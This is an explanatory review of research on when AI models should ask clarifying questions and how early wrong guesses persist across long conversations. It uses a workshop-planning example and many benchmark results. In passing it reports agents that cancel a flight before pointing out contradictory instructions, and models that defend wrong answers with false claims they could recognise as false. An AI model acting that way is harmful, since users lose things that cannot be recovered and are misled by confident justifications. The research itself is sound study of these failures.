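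Qwen's accuracy fell from 51% on the second turn to 21% on the third, but Gemini's rose from 64% to 80%, so the researchers' finding that models do worse as a dialogue gets longer doesn't hold for every model. Only users who had given unhelpful answers reached a third turn, so a model that asks at every opportunity will do well there. The dialogues averaged 66 tokens, which is too short to show what happens after three weeks of planning.

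Luo and colleagues built ClarifyAgent, a system that marks each detail the task needs as unfilled, filled or in conflict. It also estimates what kind of user it has, and it stops asking when the necessary details are filled and consistent, or when another question is unlikely to help. With this system, Llama 3.1 8B made the right decision 88% of the time, up from 71%. Telling the same model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 65%.

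### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a question and correcting a wrong guess both take up the user's time. Suppose the assistant is about to write the invitation, programme and handouts for Ana's workshop in English because she hasn't mentioned a language. It estimates a 30% chance that she wants Portuguese, in which case the documents will need 40 minutes of rework. The expected rework from going ahead is therefore 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes. A question would take 2 minutes of her time, so the assistant should ask.

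Now suppose she has pasted in several emails to the participants, all in English. The chance that she wants Portuguese may be only 3%, which makes the expected loss 1.2 minutes, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. The break-even point is 5%, because 5% of 40 minutes is 2 minutes.

This is a case of value of information, a measure from decision theory of how much better a decision would be with an answer than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version for language model agents. Let θ stand for what the user might want, b(θ) for the probability that the agent gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) for how good action a would be if θ were true. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

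V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Each possible answer y to a question q would change the agent's probabilities from b to b_y. Before it asks, it can work out how well it expects to do afterwards by averaging over the answers:

V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y)

The value of the question is the difference:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

If asking a question reduces the outcome's value by c, the agent asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c if that is above zero, and otherwise acts. In the first workshop example, V(b) is −12 minutes and V_post is 0, because Ana's answer removes the risk. The question is therefore worth 12 minutes, or 10 after subtracting c.

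Traum's rough measure divides the benefit of a check by its cost, which helps in choosing between checks. Subtracting the cost from the benefit instead, with both in the same unit, also shows when to stop, because a check is worth making only if the result is positive.

Under the formula, a question is worth nothing if no answer to it would change what the assistant does. The assistant may not know whether Ana will travel to Lisbon by train, but the budget for the room and the lunches doesn't depend on it. Being unsure is therefore not enough reason to ask. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" works badly because it treats doubt about the wording of a greeting the same as doubt about the date.

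Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game with 100 animals, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the alternatives for each task and the method needed no tuning. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess. On the game and diagnosis combined, with a small penalty for each question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best rule based on confidence.

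In these tests the researchers set the value of a correct answer and the penalty for asking a question. An assistant in actual use has to estimate both, along with its own chance of being wrong. Dong and colleagues obtained that last estimate by prompting the model to state its probabilities. If the model's estimate is 3% when the true chance is 30%, it will skip a question that would have saved Ana 10 minutes on average, and the error can't be detected from the formula.

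### Stating a guess and carrying on

The assistant can also draft the invitation in English and add, "I've assumed English. Would you prefer Portuguese?" Ana then needs to reply only if the guess was wrong.

This works well when Ana notices the guess and can correct it quickly. Suppose that changing the language at this early stage takes 4 minutes, and that missing the note leads to the full 40 minutes of rework later. If the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and Ana is sure to notice it, the expected delay is 1.2 minutes, less than the 2 minutes a question would take. If she notices only 80% of the time, the expected delay rises to 0.3 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40), or about 3.4 minutes, and the assistant should ask first. The two choices are equal when she notices about 93% of the time. The assistant should therefore put a guess where she will see it, rather than on the twelfth line of a long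 reply.

REVOIR, the method Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, accounts for later corrections when deciding whether to ask. It lists several things the user might mean and uses a language model to simulate how the user would respond to a question or to an attempt at the task. The value of attempting the task includes what the assistant would learn from a correction, minus a penalty for making the user correct it. The assistant asks only if asking has the higher value.

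REVOIR was tested on ambiguous factual questions in two versions. In one, the assistant's first answer ended the conversation. In the other, a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for the other methods. REVOIR also did better in a task where a simulated household assistant cooks for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users, it met 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions met 44% and asked about five times as many.

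When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer before it replied, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request. Their own method looks only one step ahead, and they have not yet tested it with real users.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, has included both stating assumptions and asking questions. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" from an early 2025 version. According to OpenAI, users and developers could override most of the guidelines in that version, so Ana could have told the assistant to ask less. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an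 assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. Value of information is one way to decide when asking is appropriate. An assistant needs much less doubt to justify asking before it deletes files than before it sorts them into folders, because the user can undo the sorting.

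Agents don't seem to make this distinction reliably. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out. The other differed in one respect, such as a missing detail or an ambiguous instruction, so the agent should have refused or asked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. It scored 69% when a detail was missing, but no model scored above 53% when the instruction was ambiguous.

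The models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only called for a report. If their behavior had reflected how much harm a mistake could do, they should have been more careful with the first kind. In one task, seven models pointed out that the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other only after cancelling it, when a question could no longer protect the user's original seat.

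### How much questions help on long tasks

Interruptions matter more when a user has handed over a long task and gone to do something else. To study this, Pu and colleagues took tasks that models could already do, at least in part, and deleted one or two pieces of information. They sorted the missing pieces into four kinds:

- **Goal:** what the agent should produce, as in "Write the summary."
- **Constraint:** a limit or rule, such as the budget for a flight.
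- **Input:** which file, data source or tool to use.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as who "the team" is.

They ran each shortened task several times to see whether the missing information mattered. For some tasks every attempt failed without it, for others the results varied, and for others the agents could work it out themselves. The finished collection, LHAW, has 285 tasks. The table gives results for the 100 from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

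| Model | Success without questions | Success with questions | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Being able to ask made a large difference but didn't fully make up for the missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every one of these tasks when given the complete version.

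GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. A model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included any questions, against 22% for Sonnet and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common fault across the models was putting several questions into one.

However, the model that asked more sometimes improved more. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% and its rate stayed at 79%. Scoring models by gain per question would favour one that asks a single excellent question and leaves the other problems unsolved. The value-of-information rule avoids this because it has the model keep asking until another question isn't worthwhile.

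Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was, and it asked fewer questions when the user was busier. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the user was supposedly sitting and waiting to help, and 124 when the user was an executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Asking less also reduced the benefit, since questions added 25.6 percentage points to the agent's score for partial progress with the waiting user, but only 16.7 with the executive. Ana could therefore tell the assistant at the start whether she wants it to check with her or proceed without asking.

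Replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", was sometimes worse than deleting it. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption about the vague phrase, whereas they had a chance to notice when the detail was missing entirely. If Ana writes "use the usual format" and has never described one, the assistant may therefore be less likely to ask than if she hadn't mentioned a format at all.

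### When to ask during a task

The value of an answer changes as work proceeds. If the assistant learns that Ana wants Portuguese before it writes anything, it loses nothing. If it learns after translating the handouts and sending the invitation, some of the work is wasted and some of the damage is permanent. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here VOI(0) is the value of having the information at the start, and C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on it. If half the actions so far depended on the language, the answer can be worth at most half what it was worth at the start. This limit assumes the agent can't undo those actions.

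They tested the idea on 84 tasks adapted from LHAW. They inserted the missing information at a fixed point, as if the user had just remembered to mention it, rather than waiting for the agent to ask. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at asking for it. They set the insertion point as a share of the steps the agent took when it had full instructions. In the table, a task again counts as successful if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

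| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while information about inputs keeps some value until about halfway. Both claims rest mainly on MCP-Atlas, where the goal result comes from 18 combinations of task and model. Those tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% mark is the first or second step. The goal result therefore means that the agent should know the goal before it starts, which is sensible but less surprising. For inputs, the gain at the halfway point was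 only three percentage points.

In the software repairs, information about the goal still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through. Agents that received it then succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never received it. These results contradict the paper's broader claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Perhaps an agent can change code more easily than it can undo a series of tool calls. In TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with full instructions, so timing made little visible difference.

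Ana's assistant should therefore settle what she wants before starting work, and ask about a particular file or price list before reaching the step that needs it. The models didn't do this in Gulati and colleagues' 300 sessions without inserted information. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at the halfway point. Sonnet succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that Sonnet's questions were better.

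### Training models to ask

Developers mostly train language models to give good answers, and a question looks like a poor answer to a grader who sees only that turn, because its benefit comes after the user replies. The training method in *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, scores the simulated conversations by how well they serve the user's goal, and trains the model to prefer replies that lead to better ones. A short question can then score higher than a long answer based on a wrong guess.

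Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward the question more directly. They trained a small model to watch an agent at work and ask the user a question when something seemed to be missing. Its reward measures how much the exchange helped the model to predict what the user really wanted:

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

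G is a written statement of the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and the answer. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal more probable and zero if the model asks nothing, so a useless or distracting question can score lower than not asking. The simulated user in training revealed details only in response to specific questions. Otherwise the model could have earned a high reward by asking something general and letting the user explain everything.

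Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five agents on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered average success. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that a model judge considered well written, one agent succeeded on 8.0% of airline tasks, compared with 14.3% when no questions were asked.

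The gains were small partly because missing information wasn't the main obstacle. Giving that same agent the user's full intentions at the outset raised its average success only from 15.4% to 18%, so most of its failures must have had causes that asking the user questions would not have fixed.

Information gain also differs from value of information because it rewards learning about the user's goal even when the answer doesn't change what the agent should do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two by building a version of REVOIR that chose questions by information gain. They also tested a rule that kept asking questions until the model was sure enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, in conversations that ended with the model's first answer, both methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

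## How wrong early guesses persist in a conversation

A wrong guess does little harm if the assistant drops it once the user supplies the missing detail. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this by giving them the same information either in one message or in pieces over several turns. The models did much worse when it came in pieces.

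### Splitting an instruction into shards

The researchers began with tasks that normally come as one complete instruction. In one of them, a boy called Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. They split this into five short messages, which they call shards. Reworded slightly, these are:

1. How long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight?
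2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard gives the overall goal, and each later one adds a detail. After four shards, an assistant might reasonably answer "three hours". The fifth makes that answer wrong, because Jay loses eight snowballs an hour and so needs five hours. The assistant now has to retract the answer it gave the user.

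The researchers used GPT-4o to draft the shards, then corrected them by hand. The 600 finished instructions cover six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It could see all the shards and revealed at most one per turn, reworded to fit the conversation. On tasks with a right answer, the conversation ended when the assistant found it or the shards ran out. The assistant could therefore make several attempts, whereas a model that received everything at once had only one. The researchers inspected 200 of these conversations and found that errors in the simulation affected the outcome in about 2%.

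They compared five types of conversation:

| Type | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concat | All the shards as a bulleted list in one message |
| Sharded | One shard per turn |
| Recap | One shard per turn, then a final message repeating them all |
| Snowball | One new shard per turn, with all the earlier ones repeated each time |

A model might do worse in Sharded than in Full because splitting the instruction lost information or made it harder to follow. Concat controls for this by using the same shards. If a model does well in Concat and badly in Sharded, the cause must be that the shards were spread over a conversation.

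### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on Full, Concat and Sharded, with ten runs of every instruction in each. This came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. If S is the set of scores from N runs of one instruction, each between 0 and 100, their three measures are

P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

A = 90th percentile of S

U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

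P is average performance. A is aptitude, or how well the model does when a conversation goes well. U is unreliability, the gap between its good and bad conversations. The appendix has an example of a model whose average falls from 90 to 60 over ten instructions, which can happen in very different ways:

| | Results over ten runs of each instruction | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Always succeeds on nine, never on one | 90 | 90 | 0 |
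| Sharded, if the model is less able | Always succeeds on six, never on four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sharded, if the model is less reliable | Succeeds on nine in six or seven runs, never on one | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Average performance was 39% lower in Sharded than in Full. Every model did worse on every task, though sometimes only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97% to 68% on Python functions and from 98% to 36% on software commands. In Concat, the models kept 95.1% of their Full performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

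Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a given instruction, a model's scores in good and bad conversations differed by 50 points on average. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable rather than less able. But their measures exaggerate this contrast, because four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. On these tasks, a model that went from always succeeding to succeeding one time in five would show no loss of aptitude. Average performance is the safer measure, and it matters more to Ana because she will plan her workshop only once.

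In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the researchers split an instruction into only two shards, so the effect isn't limited to users who reveal details unusually slowly. In another, neither model did clearly worse when it translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences don't change the existing translation, but one new detail can change the whole answer to a maths problem. Ana's budget is more like the maths problem, because a different number of guests changes the lunches, the total and perhaps the room.

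### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the finished conversations. They first considered premature answers. On the Python and maths tasks, models varied in how soon they gave a complete answer, and those that waited did better:

| When the first complete answer came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
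| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

On the other four tasks, models usually answered in the first turn, so there was little to compare. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and those guesses may conflict with what the user says later. Some problems may also be both more likely to get an early answer and harder to get right.

The second proposed cause is that models rely too much on their earlier answers. On three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, a model's answers got longer with each attempt. Even the correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in Sharded, compared with 668 in Full. This suggests that models edit their previous answer instead of starting again, and leave in parts based on a guess they have since abandoned.

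Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn, and the model cited the ones it used. At the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, while 8% were to documents from the second or third. Models show a similar pattern with long texts outside conversations, so this neglect may have little to do with guessing.

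The last cause is verbosity. The researchers sorted the ten runs of each instruction by the length of the model's replies, to compare the same model on the same problem. The runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 and those with the longest averaged 35.6. The gap was wider for database queries, at 43.8 against 31.3, but for software commands the runs with the shortest replies scored lowest. Longer replies probably contain more guesses, though a conversation that is already going badly might also produce longer replies. None of this evidence comes from varying one cause at a time, so it can't show which of the four matters most.

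### Repeating what the user said

The remaining two types of conversation test whether reminders help. These are average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A recap at the end recovered about half of the loss. The final message in Recap gives the model the same information as Concat, all in one place, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in Recap. The difference must come from the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own wrong answers.

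Recap is also hard to use in practice, because no one can know in advance which message will be the last. Repeating everything at every turn avoids that problem but recovered only 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

Laban and colleagues also lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With GPT-4o's temperature at zero, its unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 in Full but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in Sharded. It was still 29.7 in Sharded when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains even at that setting, and one different word early on can change the rest of a conversation.

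They advise asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has told it, then starting a new conversation with the result. Ana should read that list before she pastes it. If it includes the assistant's guess of 30 euros for lunch, the guess will look like her own statement in the new conversation.

### Newer models and a rival explanation

The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025. The code is public on Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, and other researchers have since run the test on newer models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that all five models they tested still did worse in Sharded than in Full. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

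*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop for GPT-5.2, from above 90% to 48.5%. Its tests used only the four pass-or-fail tasks, where scores can fall further, and revealed the shards in a logical order. Newer models clearly still have the problem, but its size depends a good deal on the set-up.

In all these tests, the simulated user never changes their mind and supplies every detail by the end. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse. But they might go better in one respect, because a real user who reads "three hours" may immediately object that the assistant has forgotten about melting.

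Liu and colleagues see the problem as a mismatch between what the user wants and how the model reads it. They divide the task into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

C is the conversation so far, R is the reply, and I is what the user wants, with the sum taken over every possible I. P(R | I) reflects how well the model does a task once it knows what the task is, and P(I | C) reflects how well it works out what the user wants. Liu and colleagues argue that the failure is in P(I | C). When a user leaves something out, the model assumes what an average user would want. They consider it reasonable for the model to answer early on that basis, because training rewards models for being helpful.

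They also observe that a model may treat the user's next remark as confirming its last answer when the user meant to correct that answer. For example, if the assistant prices lunch at 30 euros and Ana replies that three guests are vegetarian, the assistant may assume she has agreed to the price, and she may not notice.

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues had a second model, the mediator, read the conversation and write one complete request, and the assistant worked from that request alone. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. GPT-4o-mini reached only 54.7% with a summary instead and 56.5% with a memory tool, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

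The experiment doesn't show that misread intentions are the main problem either. The mediator followed rules drawn from earlier conversations, and one rule was to use only the user's details and ignore the assistant's replies, so it removed the old wrong answers as well as clarifying the request. Missing information also explains only why a model guesses at first. By the end of a sharded conversation the model has all the details, and the Concat results show that models can use those same details well.

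Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed most of the gap by training five small open models, although Liu and colleagues claim that better training alone can't close it. In the first stage, Chen and colleagues trained each model to wait or ask for missing details, and to answer only when it had them all. This made the models too reluctant to answer. In the second stage, they ran two copies of each model on every problem, one with all the shards in a single message and the other with the shards spread over a conversation. They then adjusted the second copy to bring its word-by-word predictions for the final answer closer to the first copy's.

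After training, the models' scores on maths problems split across several messages reached 92% to 100% of what the original models had scored with the whole problem in one message. No stronger model wrote the final answers they learned from, so they must already have had the ability. Chen and colleagues haven't shown that the method works on the largest models or with users who don't follow the script.

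### Three ways a mistake can last

An early mistake can affect later replies in three ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose Ana's assistant has guessed 30 euros for lunch, and she later pastes in a caterer's menu at 42 euros a head. The lunches now cost 840 euros and the whole plan costs 1,740, which leaves 260 euros of her 2,000-euro budget.

| Mechanism | What happens in the workshop | What would help |
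|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on its own text | Having guessed one price, the assistant goes on guessing others without saying so | Removing or shortening its earlier replies |
| Building on an error | It correctly subtracts 1,500 from 2,000 and suggests spending the 500 on a photographer | Finding everything that used the wrong figure and working it out again |
| Failing to notice a conflict | It reads the menu and still budgets 30 euros a head | Comparing new information with earlier assumptions |

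The sharded conversations mix all three. Other experiments separate them better.

### Conditioning on its own text

Li and colleagues tested how much a model's own replies contribute to the loss. In finished sharded conversations, they replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. The models had lost an average of about 19 points between Full and Sharded, so removing their earlier replies recovered about a seventh of the loss.

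That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 22 points on software commands and fell by 13 on Python functions, perhaps because an earlier draft helps a model write a program. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. In a smaller comparison, replacing each original reply with "Acknowledged", repeated to the same length, worked just as well, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the conversation.

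Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than Full. Changing a single reply could improve the result in 64% of them, but 58% of the replacements made no difference. Rerunning a conversation can change its result by chance, so they compared some of the edited conversations with unedited reruns. The edited ones scored 8 points higher on average. An assistant would benefit from dropping the right reply, but this method can identify that reply only after the conversation is over.

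An assistant's earlier replies also seem to cause errors in ordinary chats. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 write new replies within 150 real conversations, keeping the earlier replies from the original chats. A model used as a judge flagged 14% of the new replies for wrongly carrying over something from an earlier reply, and 39% of the conversations had at least one flagged reply. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, but the model kept a setting that suited only the old method.

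When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in every case they retested. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies, rather than their length, causes the problem. But removing the replies also removes anything that could carry over, so this result was almost certain. The length comparison by Li and colleagues is better evidence because it measured whether the final answers were right.

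Mistakes in a conversation can also make further mistakes more likely, even when the later steps don't depend on them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. That chance falls to one half after

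H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. For p = 0.99, H is about 69. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, but its chance of a perfect run fell below one half within 15 turns. Its accuracy must have been getting worse as it went along.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With no errors in the history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier totals don't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce likely text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

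Larger models were just as susceptible to earlier wrong answers. Qwen3 models that reasoned before replying were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling other models to check their work helped only partly, but removing old turns reduced the effect.

Reasoning did not give the same protection in the sharded conversations, where the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as that of other models. Their replies were 33% longer on average, which left more room for guesses. A running total also follows one fixed rule throughout, while in a sharded conversation the model has to work out which details came from the user and which it made up. More reasoning won't necessarily lead it to ask the user.

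How reliably a model tracks information also depends on the kind of information. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the model kept an accurate counter where it had failed to keep the running total. It wrote the counter out at every step and only had to add one. It may therefore be easier for an assistant to keep a plain list of agreed figures than to work out Ana's remaining budget again from the whole conversation.

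### Building on an error

An error can outlast the conversation if the assistant has written it into a file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields of work, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. They paired each edit with a second one that, if done correctly, would restore the original document. For example, a model split a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order.

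Each edit took place in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier replies and damage could carry over only through the document. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. A few bad edits caused most of the damage. The best models tended to corrupt content instead of deleting it, which makes the damage harder to spot. For example, if an edit changed Ana's limit from 2,000 euros to 1,200, the new number would look plausible to the model in the next session.

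The damage accumulated without accelerating. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after its first pair of edits. If it had kept losing the same share of what remained, it would have scored 56% after ten pairs, but it scored 71.5%. The results therefore show that errors last from one session to the next, but not that they cause new ones. Models are improving quickly at this. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, finished with 14.7%. Python was the exception among the 52 fields, with 17 of the 19 models handling it almost perfectly.

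All four GPT models tested with tools for reading, writing and running code did slightly worse than without them, perhaps because they still rewrote much of the text themselves. The set-up was basic, and a better-designed system might do more to protect the parts of a file that an edit shouldn't touch.

### Failing to notice a conflict

A model can miss a conflict even when it has the information to catch it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 answered no, giving 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason. The product is actually 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

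Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before working out the answer. When that answer was wrong, they then justified it. In a new session, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers call this hallucination snowballing, because the first error leads the model to make claims it would otherwise reject.

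Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers, and current reasoning models do this by default. But it didn't make the older models better at catching a mistake once they had made one. In about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown it separately. Raising the temperature didn't help either.

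In a sharded conversation, the model's guess conflicts with something the user has said. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in real chats, where the most common fault was that the model kept the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something different. The new-session results suggest a check. Before relying on the price of lunch, the assistant could send a separate request containing only Ana's messages and the current budget, and ask whether each figure agrees with what she wrote. That request would include the guessed 30 euros and the caterer's 42, but not the four earlier budgets that repeat the guess.

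## How length and summarising weaken access to earlier statements

The assistant can check a budget against Ana's own messages only if it can still find them. By the third week, the message with her 2,000-euro limit may be 100,000 tokens back, or a summary may have replaced it.

### How attention reaches earlier text

A language model finds earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To produce each new token, it scores every token in the context window for relevance and takes in information from each according to its weight. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its weight is

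wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum covers every token in the window. The weights always add up to 1, so in a longer text more tokens compete for the same total. Suppose one token scores 7 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Among 1,000 others it gets about 52% of the weight, and among 100,000 it gets about 1%. Real models repeat this calculation many times in parallel and in successive layers, and their scores vary much more, so the loss is less regular than in this example.

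Position matters too. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that the models of that time used information best when it came at the beginning or end of a long input. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, saw the same dip in the middle on easier questions. On harder ones, longer inputs lowered scores wherever the information was.

### Finding a statement without matching words

Older tests hid one sentence in a long text and asked about it in much the same words. Llama 3.3 70B answered 98.5% of these questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues removed the shared words. In one example, the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

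They tested 12 models with 58 pairs of sentences and questions, placing each sentence at 26 points in text assembled from books.

| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% |

The models could make the connection in a short text, so the difficulty was finding the sentence in a long one. On questions that needed one step of association, listing four possible names, including the right one, raised Llama's score at 32,000 tokens from 56% to 93% because attention could match the name in the text. Reasoning before answering helped, but on the ten hardest pairs OpenAI's o1 still fell from 99.9% in short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

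Suppose Ana mentioned in the first week that one guest uses a wheelchair, and now asks whether a restaurant up two flights of stairs would suit everyone. Her question shares no important word with the earlier message, so the assistant could easily overlook that message. It would be more likely to find the message if she asked about wheelchair access.

The models in the table date from 2024, and the best models now handle far longer inputs. The GraphWalks test fills the input with a list of links between points and measures how well a model can find the points reachable from a given start. According to the reference site Agentpedia, Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, as staying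 focused across millions of tokens on long tasks.

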